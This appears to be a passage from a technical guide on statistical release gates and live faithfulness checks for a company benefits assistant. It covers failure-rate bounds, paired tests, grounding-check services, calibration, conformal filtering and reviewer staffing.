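Suppose a new version gives no unfaithful answers to the 300 questions about money or health. As with the needle trials, its true failure rate could still be above zero. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three), which here is 1%. With three failures, the most that the gate allows, the upper bound rises to about 2.6%. Meeting the gate's 1% limit therefore doesn't prove that the true rate is below 1%.

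A company that wants proof that a model is faithful enough can assume that its failure rate is at or above the tolerated level until the data show otherwise, as *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of general answers are unfaithful, the company could allow at most 12 failures in 400. The table compares that limit with the gate's limit of 24.

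| True rate of unfaithful answers | Chance of passing with a limit of 24 | Chance of passing with a limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Almost 100% | 94% |
| 4% | 98% | 19% |
| 6% | 55% | Under 1% |
| 8% | 8% | Almost zero |

The limit of 12 rarely passes a bad version, but it would block a version with a true rate of 4% about four times out of five. The limit of 24 almost never blocks such a version, but it passes a version with a true rate of 6% more than half the time. With 400 questions, changing the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a larger test reduces both.

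These figures assume that people label the answers. Feng and colleagues also adjust the limit for grading by a model judge. If the judge catches 80% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones, a 6% limit on unfaithful answers becomes a 9.5% limit on flagged ones. Their method then lowers the limit to allow for chance in the test and in the judge's measured error rates. If the company had measured those rates on 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful answers, the limit would drop to about 21 flags, and the current version, with about 32, would fail. For a gate this small, the company should have people label the answers.

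### Fixed limits and comparison with the current version

A fixed limit can reflect how much harm the company is willing to accept, and it works for a first release, when there is no earlier version to compare against. It also stops slow decline. If three releases each raised the true rate by one point, taking it from 4% to 7%, comparing each release with the previous one on 400 questions would probably miss every increase.

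The problem with a fixed limit is that the score depends on the questions, so a good version could exceed 6% on a harder set and a bad one could stay under it on an easier set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that a model's score usually has no meaning in itself and is useful mainly for comparison with other models' scores. When two versions answer the same questions under the same labelling rules, the difficulty of the set affects both. But if the current version is bad, a new version can pass the comparison and still be bad.

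The company's gate therefore uses both kinds of rule. They can disagree, and a small test often leaves the comparison unsettled.

### Twenty new failures and twelve repairs

Suppose the new version gives 24 unfaithful answers to the 400 general questions, compared with 16 for the current one. The new version just meets the fixed limit, but the rate of unfaithful answers seems to have risen from 4% to 6%.

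If each version had answered a separate random set of questions, the company would need far more than 400 answers to be sure. The number required for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 4% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860 answers per version

Since both versions answered the same questions, the company can compare them question by question.

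| | New version faithful | New version unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Current version faithful | 364 | 20 |
| Current version unfaithful | 12 | 4 |

The versions had the same result on 368 questions, which carry no information about which version is better. McNemar's test, a method from 1947 that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the other 32. If the versions were equally good, a changed result would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure. The test statistic is:

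(20 − 12)² / (20 + 12) = 64/32 = 2.0

That corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.16, meaning two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. Significance at the 5% level requires a statistic above 3.84, so the test does not establish a rise.

The result doesn't rule out an increase either, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 4.8. If the true rate had risen by two points, a test of this size would have detected it only about 29% of the time. A team that reported "no significant difference" and released the version would be treating a weak test as evidence that the rate hadn't risen.

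Pairing helps most when the versions tend to fail on the same questions. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Here the versions share only four failures, so the gain is small. The company would need to run both versions on about 1,560 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point rise. If the versions disagreed on 4% of questions instead of 8%, about 780 would be enough.

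Before paying for more questions, someone should read the 32 answers that changed, because some of the labels may be wrong. If most of the new failures come from one chapter of the manual, the team may be able to find and fix a single cause. The company should also check how the errors would affect staff, since 20 wrong phone numbers matter less than five invented benefits.

Some of the changes may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. To measure this, the company can run the current version twice and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. If the second run showed 11 new failures and 12 repairs, most of the 32 changes would probably be noise.

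Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces that noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparison with averaging can detect differences several times smaller. Miller warns against making the model less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. Averaging also can't replace a broad set of questions, because repeating a question about dental cover doesn't test how the model answers questions about parental leave.

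If the company does add questions, it should decide how many in advance. If it keeps adding questions until the result looks acceptable, it will eventually pass some bad versions by luck.

The company also has to decide whether an inconclusive result should block a release. The gate blocks a release only if the new version is significantly worse. A stricter gate would require evidence that the new version is no more than, say, two points worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets bounds of this kind before testing. With 20 new failures and 12 repairs, the new version could be up to 4.3 points worse at 95% confidence, so it would fail the stricter gate. With 16 of each, it could still be up to 2.3 points worse and would also fail. The company would need about 1,240 questions to give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing.

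With only 400 questions, keeping the current version is the safer choice unless the new one fixes something important.

### A gate for clinical notes

Doctors face a similar decision about software that writes notes from recorded consultations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, nearly all with GPT-4. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Unsupported sentences counted as hallucinations, and missing relevant information counted as omissions. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

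Across all the experiments, 191 of 12,999 sentences were hallucinated (1.47%), and 84 of those were major. This amounts to about two hallucinated sentences for every five notes, though the rate looks low because it is calculated per sentence.

The researchers changed the prompt or the workflow and compared versions on the same transcripts. Experiment 3 used a structured prompt, which Experiment 8 refined. In Experiment 5, the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note.

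| Errors in 25 notes | Experiment 3 | Experiment 5 | Experiment 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 47 | 10 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 | 74 |

Extracting the facts first made the notes so much worse that Asgari and colleagues did not put the change forward for clinical safety review. The comparison with Experiment 3 in effect served as a release gate.

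The evidence for Experiment 8 is weaker. If errors are independent, the fall from four major hallucinations to one has a *p*-value of about 0.38, so it could easily be chance. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is more convincing, with a *p*-value of about 0.02. But errors in the same note may share a cause, and 25 notes is a small sample. The researchers also refined their prompts on the same transcripts they used for testing, which probably makes the later results look too good. All of them worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from its product.

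A company can sometimes release part of a system and hold back the part that fails. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a hospital system in Taiwan in which the model sometimes invented an average body temperature. The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to confirm each note, but judged the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly, but kept it for summarizing examination reports. If the benefits assistant failed only on payment limits, the company could show staff the manual's table for those questions.

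### How a gate goes wrong

If the company uses a model as the judge, an update that reduces the judge's false alarms can look like an improvement in the assistant. The gate should therefore specify the judge's exact version and require the company to regrade the current assistant's answers whenever it replaces the judge.

**Developers tune the prompt on the test questions.** A developer who sees that the assistant invented cover for adult braces might add a line about braces to the prompt. The assistant then passes that test question but may still invent cover for hearing aids. Feng and colleagues list this over-optimization among the things that distort test scores. Developers should tune the prompt on a separate set of questions and learn only whether a version passed the gate.

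Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad version will pass, even if nobody sees the questions. A version with a true failure rate of 8% has about an 8% chance of meeting the limit of 24 failures. If a team submitted ten such versions and their results were independent, there would be a more than even chance that at least one would pass. The company should limit the number of attempts and regularly replace some of the questions, running the current version on the new ones to keep the comparison fair.

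**An average can hide a bad category.** Suppose 40 of the 400 questions concern parental leave. The current version fails two of these and 14 of the other questions. A new version fails ten parental leave questions and eight others. Its total of 18 meets the limit, although a quarter of its answers about parental leave are unfaithful. The company should count failures by category and have someone review any sharp rise. Automatically blocking a release whenever one category looks bad would cause too many false alarms, because a few categories will look bad by chance.

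**The gate has too many metrics.** If a gate has ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of failing a version that is no worse, it will block 40% of such versions (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and staff will get used to overruling it. Tightening each metric's significance level to 0.5% brings the total back to about 5% but makes real faults harder to detect. It is better to let a few important metrics block a release and use the rest for diagnosis. The same problem affects public rankings. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a comparison of many models and corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

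**Treating related questions as independent understates the standard error.** If the 400 questions were 100 questions in four wordings each, the assistant would often pass or fail all four wordings together, so the test would provide much less information than 400 independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that ignored grouping by passage.

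**The test could become easier than real use.** The company's test is currently harder than live use, but that could change without a new release. Suppose 90% of live questions are simple and 10% are complex, and the system gives unfaithful answers to 2% of the simple ones and 12% of the complex ones. The overall rate is 3%. If half of the questions were complex during the annual enrolment period, the same version would give unfaithful answers to 7% of questions, or 140 a day. The company should therefore refresh its test set with recent staff questions and include some from enrolment periods. Few medical researchers check whether results hold in new settings. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only two of which used data from outside the setting where the system was developed.

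### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published AI 600-1, the generative AI profile for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile is voluntary and uses the word "confabulation" for hallucination. It suggests that organizations compare a system's output with known correct answers, document how they check facts, and verify that their test data represents the people who will use the system. It also warns against relying too heavily on metrics without understanding their limits. Organizations apply the profile according to their own tolerance for risk.

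Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no numerical threshold, so providers have to choose and justify their own.

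Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, these requirements apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. If the company's assistant were high-risk, a major release after that date could bring it under Article 15.

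The assistant probably isn't high-risk if it only explains the manual. The European Commission places a similar assistant, which answers new employees' questions about company policies, outside the high-risk category for recruitment, but warns that it may fall into another high-risk category if it affects the terms of employment. The company's assistant could become high-risk if the company let it decide who qualifies for a benefit. For public benefits, the Commission treats a chatbot as high-risk if its case-specific legal answers influence an official's decision on eligibility. It exempts a chatbot that only supplies facts, such as an applicant's age, for the official to review.

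## Checking answers in live use

The live check has to find about 60 unfaithful answers among 2,000 a day while employees wait. To limit delay and expense, the company can run fast, cheap checks on every answer and use slow, expensive ones only on the answers that remain in doubt.

### Exact checks and invented court cases

The check that takes the least compute is a lookup that needs no language model. If the assistant cites page 412 of a 400-page manual, ordinary software can reject the citation in milliseconds. Software can also test whether a link opens, whether a quoted sentence appears on the cited page, and whether every amount in the answer, except those the assistant calculated, appears in the fetched passages.

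Lawyers who don't look up the cases a model cites can end up filing invented ones. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that involve such material. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. The recent figures may still grow as he finds more decisions, and the database can't include made-up material that nobody noticed.

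Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, says the hallucinated content in court filings is typically fake citations, so looking up the citations before filing would have caught much of it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool for this from the Free Law Project, a non-profit. It compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's collection and flags any it can't find. A filer should also check that the case names match, because an invented case may carry a real case's citation number.

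Looking up a citation can't show whether a real case supports the argument. Hicks recommends reading the case carefully to check that, and using a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision, to find cases that are no longer good law. These errors matter even when a system searches real documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that use RAG hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

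### From cheap checks to expensive ones

After the lookup, a small checker can compare every answer with its passages. At 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, it flags 242 answers a day, of which 48 are unfaithful. A model judge can then grade those 242, and a person can read the ones the judge also marks as unfaithful.

| Check | Answers per day | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | 2,000 | Milliseconds |
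| Small checker | 2,000 | Under half a second |
| Model judge | 242 | Several seconds |
| Person | About 48 | Minutes to hours |

The last row assumes that the judge catches 80% of the unfaithful answers it receives and wrongly fails 5% of the faithful ones. It would flag 38 unfaithful answers and about ten faithful ones. Adding the judge cuts the reading by four-fifths, but it also clears ten unfaithful answers that the small checker had caught, so 22 of the day's 60 unfaithful answers reach staff instead of 12. The real result could be worse, since checkers often misjudge the same answers.

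A small checker can still be accurate. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared small entailment models with prompted language models at scoring claims in machine-written biographies. The best entailment model matched or beat the language models. The paper reports a more than 100-fold reduction in computation, but its estimates for a single call give about a 29-fold reduction against gpt-oss-20b. The reduction would exceed 100-fold against a judge that averages five replies per claim, as some in the study did.

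### Grounding checks from Amazon, Microsoft and Google

A company can also pay for a service that compares answers with source texts. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* and Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* each document one.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Source, question and answer | Sources and answer, plus the question for question answering | Answer and reference texts |
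| Output | One score for grounding and one for relevance | Grounded or ungrounded, with explanations in a slower mode | Support score from 0 to 1, citations and optional scores per claim |
| Size limits | 100,000 characters of source, 1,000 of question, 5,000 of answer | Vary by mode | 200 texts of 10,000 characters each, and an answer of 4,096 words and full stops |

Amazon blocks an answer if either score is below a threshold that the customer sets. Its default "Classic" tier supports English, French and Spanish, and it lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. The assistant would therefore get a lower score for working out that 90 days after March 1 is May 30. The "Standard" tier allows for reasoning, and the same answer can score differently in each tier. If a customer updates the settings without specifying the tier, Amazon resets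 it to Classic, which could change how many answers are blocked.

Google's service takes less than 500 milliseconds and treats each sentence as one claim. A sentence that is partly wrong counts as wholly ungrounded. In one of Google's examples, the answer's first sentence correctly names the director of *Titanic*, but its second pairs a real star with an actor who wasn't in the film. The overall score is 0.54. Google Cloud describes this score as roughly the share of claims that are supported, so one invented benefit in a ten-sentence answer might lower it only to about 0.9. A company using the service should turn on the scores for individual claims and act on the lowest.

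Microsoft's service is optimized for English. Customers set it for either medical or general content, and for either summaries or question answering. None of the three guides gives a recall or a false-alarm rate, so the company would have to measure both on its own labelled answers.

### When the text is already on the screen

Most chat systems stream an answer, showing each piece as the model writes it, so a check that needs the whole answer finishes after the user has read it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds each piece until it has been scanned, which adds some delay. The alternative mode sends the text immediately and scans it in the background.

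Grounding checks work poorly on small pieces of text. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default of one check every 50 characters. The assistant's reply about dental cover, fillings, braces and phone hours is about 210 characters long, so it would need five checks, and the first would end partway through the claim about the 90-day wait. Larger pieces are easier to judge but take longer to appear.

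The assistant's answers are short, so the company can hold each one until the small checker finishes. If an answer goes on to the judge, the screen can show the fetched passages in the meantime. A system that writes long reports could release one checked sentence at a time. If a wrong answer has already appeared, the system needs to display a correction rather than just remove the answer, because the employee may have acted on it.

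### What to do with a flagged answer

| Action | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Show the answer | The chance of error is low enough to accept | Some errors get through |
| Remove the claim | The rest of the answer makes sense without it | The remaining text may mislead |
| Try again | The search probably missed a passage | A second wrong answer may pass the check |
| Abstain | The manual doesn't settle the question | Staff lose useful answers to false alarms |
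| Send to a person | A mistake would be expensive, or the rule needs interpretation | The employee has to wait |

The sentence about adult braces is easy to remove because nothing else in the reply depends on it. Removing text from a rule with conditions is harder. Suppose the plan pays half the cost of crowns, up to $1,500 a year, and the checker wrongly removes the limit from the answer. Every remaining word is faithful to the source, but the employee may expect the plan to pay more than it will. The system should therefore remove a rule and its conditions together.

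A system that retries after the checker rejects an answer needs a limit on attempts. If the checker misses 20% of unfaithful answers and every attempt is unfaithful, one will pass within three attempts about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), assuming the misses are independent. One retry with a new search is a sensible maximum.

Microsoft offers a preview feature that rewrites unsupported text to match the source. In its example, the service changes an interest rate of 5% in an answer to the 4.5% given in the source. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft emphasizes better alignment with the source documents and does not guarantee perfect accuracy. If the manual had an outdated phone line closing time of 5 p.m. and the assistant correctly wrote 8 p.m., this kind of correction would change the answer to 5 p.m.

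If the manual has no rule on braces, the assistant can say so and give the employee the benefits office's phone number. Unlike a prompt that warns the model against making things up, abstaining after a check affects only flagged answers.

Before using the check to block answers, the company should run it silently for a few weeks. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode for this purpose, which records the check's results but takes no action.

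### Setting the threshold from costs

How doubtful an answer has to be before the system acts depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is unfaithful, C_false the cost of acting on a faithful answer, and C_miss the cost of showing an unfaithful one. Showing the answer costs *p* × C_miss on average, and acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × C_false. Acting is cheaper when:

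*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose reviewing a faithful answer costs $2 (three minutes of staff time at $40 an hour) and showing an unfaithful one costs $50 on average. The company should then review any answer whose chance of being unfaithful is above 2/52, or 3.8%, even though many of these answers are probably fine. The average answer already has a 3% chance of being unfaithful, so an answer needs to be only slightly more doubtful than average to justify a review.

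The formula assumes that intervening when an answer is unfaithful costs nothing and always prevents the harm. If the company pays $2 for every review, whatever the reviewer finds, the threshold becomes 2/50, or 4%. If reviewers also catch only 80% of errors, it rises to 2/40, or 5%.

The costs vary more by topic. A wrong closing time might cost an employee $2 worth of time, which puts the threshold at 50%. An employee who books a crown too early because of a wrong answer could lose the $600 that the plan would have paid later, which puts the threshold at 0.3%. Few checkers can establish that the risk of error is that low, so the company might always show the manual's wording for these questions.

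### Testing whether a score is a probability

The formula works only if the risk score is calibrated, so that about 20% of answers scored 0.2 really are unfaithful. To test this, the company groups a random sample of live answers by score, has people label them, and compares the scores with the results. One day's answers might look like this:

| Risk score | Answers | Average score | Unfaithful | Actual rate |
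|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1,500 | 0.04 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 258 | 0.19 | 6 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.44 | 12 | 8% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 92 | 0.79 | 36 | 39% |

This checker ranks the groups correctly but greatly overstates the risk. If the company applied the 3.8% threshold to the raw scores, it would flag at least 500 answers a day. Using the actual rates, it would set the cut-off at a raw score of 0.3, which gives the 242 flags in the earlier example.

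The company can replace each raw score with the observed rate for its group, or fit a smooth curve through the groups. It should then repeat the comparison on new answers, because a conversion always looks good on the data that produced it. Six errors in 258 answers are consistent with a true error rate of about 1.1% to 5.0%, so the second group might belong above the threshold.

Labelling all 2,000 answers would take 100 hours at three minutes each. The company can save time by labelling every answer in the top group and random samples from the others. It should not add unfaithful answers found through complaints, because they would inflate the rates.

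### Conformal filtering

Conformal filtering removes doubtful claims and comes with a statistical guarantee about what remains. It uses a score for each claim, and here a high score means strong support. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Collect *n* typical answers, split them into claims, score each claim and label it correct or incorrect.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim kept is correct.
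3. Choose an acceptable error rate *a*, sort the *n* thresholds from lowest to highest, and take the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In live use, keep only the claims that score above this threshold, and join them into an answer.

For example, the claims in the dental reply might score 0.95 for the 90-day wait, 0.91 for fillings, 0.88 for crowns, 0.62 for braces and 0.40 for the 8 p.m. closing time. The last two are wrong. The system keeps only claims that score above the threshold, so the lowest threshold that removes both is 0.62. An answer with no errors has a threshold of 0.

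With 500 answers and *a* = 0.05, the position is 501 × 0.95 = 475.95, which rounds up to the 476th. If a new answer resembles the other 500, its threshold is equally likely to fall at any position among the 501. The chance that it is no higher than the 476th is therefore at least 476/501, or just over 95%, and in that case every claim the filter keeps is correct.

The benefits assistant already meets a 95% target, so a filter set to that target would remove nothing. About 485 of 500 live answers contain no errors and have a threshold of 0, so the 476th threshold is also 0. With a 99% target, the company would use the 496th threshold, which is the fifth highest among the 15 unfaithful answers. A few labels could then change how much text the filter removes from every answer.

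The guarantee is an average over all answers, so answers about parental leave could fall well below 95%. It also depends on what the labels count as correct. An empty answer always meets it. The guarantee holds only if live answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that the two groups don't differ systematically. A new model, a new way of splitting claims or an enrolment period could each break that condition.

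Chen and colleagues deliberately made the test answers differ from the calibration answers. When they set the threshold with GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones, and the share fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored the share but left many more answers empty.

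Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the filter on systems that search up to three times, using what each search finds to write the next query. They used two models and three question sets. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers had full support. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% did, but mostly because the filter had emptied them:

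| Model and question set, 95% target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
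| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |

In the first row, users would get an answer to about one question in ten, and more than a quarter of those answers would still contain an unsupported claim. The score is probably part of the problem. It measures how closely a claim resembles a passage that also resembles the question, so a claim with one wrong number can still score well.

The experiment may also exaggerate the losses. Each cutoff was based on only 30 answers, each with its own threshold. Since 31 × 0.95 rounds up to 30, the filter always used the highest of the 30 thresholds, and one badly scored error was enough to remove most of the text. A language model supplied the labels, which may also contain errors. Anyone who uses conformal filtering should report how many answers keep any text, and how many of those are fully supported.

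### How many reviewers the company needs

Reading all 242 flagged answers at three minutes each would take people about 12 hours a day. That would require roughly two full-time reviewers, with no allowance for breaks, absences or busy periods. If the model judge screened the flagged answers first, people would read about 48 a day, which would take 2.4 hours.

The cheaper arrangement isn't necessarily the better one. At $2 a review and $50 for each unfaithful answer that reaches staff, the daily costs are:

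| Arrangement | Reviews | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| People read all 242 flags | $484 | $600 | $1,084 |
| Judge first, then people | $96 | $1,080 | $1,176 |

The judge saves almost ten hours of reading but costs the company more overall, even before paying for the judge. To break even at the same false-alarm rate, it would have to catch at least 84% of the unfaithful answers it receives, instead of 80%. These totals assume that reviewers make no mistakes, which is optimistic when four in five flags are false alarms and the quickest response is to approve everything. The company can measure how often reviewers miss errors by adding a few answers with known errors to the queue.

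If the company has only one reviewer for four hours a day, it can send that person the 80 riskiest answers. For the other 162, the assistant can show the relevant passage from the manual instead of its own answer.

### Audits, drift and new test questions

The company should also label a random sample of unflagged answers to find errors the checker missed. It should mix these into the queue of flagged answers so that reviewers don't know which are which.

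Suppose reviewers audit 50 unflagged answers a day, which takes two and a half hours. After 20 working days they have read 1,000 answers and found seven unfaithful ones. The true rate of unfaithful answers could be from about 0.3% to 1.4%, or 6 to 25 missed errors among the 1,758 unflagged answers each day. Since the checker correctly flags 48 a day, its recall is between about 65% and 89%. A single week of audits would give a much wider range.

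Audits also help detect drift, a gradual change that makes earlier measurements unreliable, but the daily number of flags is a quicker signal. With 2,000 answers a day, that number would usually vary between about 213 and 271 by chance alone. A sustained rise to 300 could mean that the assistant has become worse, that staff are asking harder questions, or that the checker has changed. To test the checker, the company can store 100 old answers with their passages and score them again every day. If their scores change, the checker has changed. Otherwise, someone should read a sample of the new flags.

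A steady number of flags doesn't prove that the assistant is working well. If the assistant began to repeat an error the checker can't detect, only audits and complaints would reveal it.

For each confirmed failure, the reviewer should record the question, the correct answer, the relevant pages and the cause. If a page was outdated, the company should correct the manual. If the search step missed a passage, the company should change that step. It should then add the question to a separate set of past failures that it runs before each release. Adding the question to the 400 general questions instead would make that set harder each month, and a rising failure rate might only reflect the new questions.
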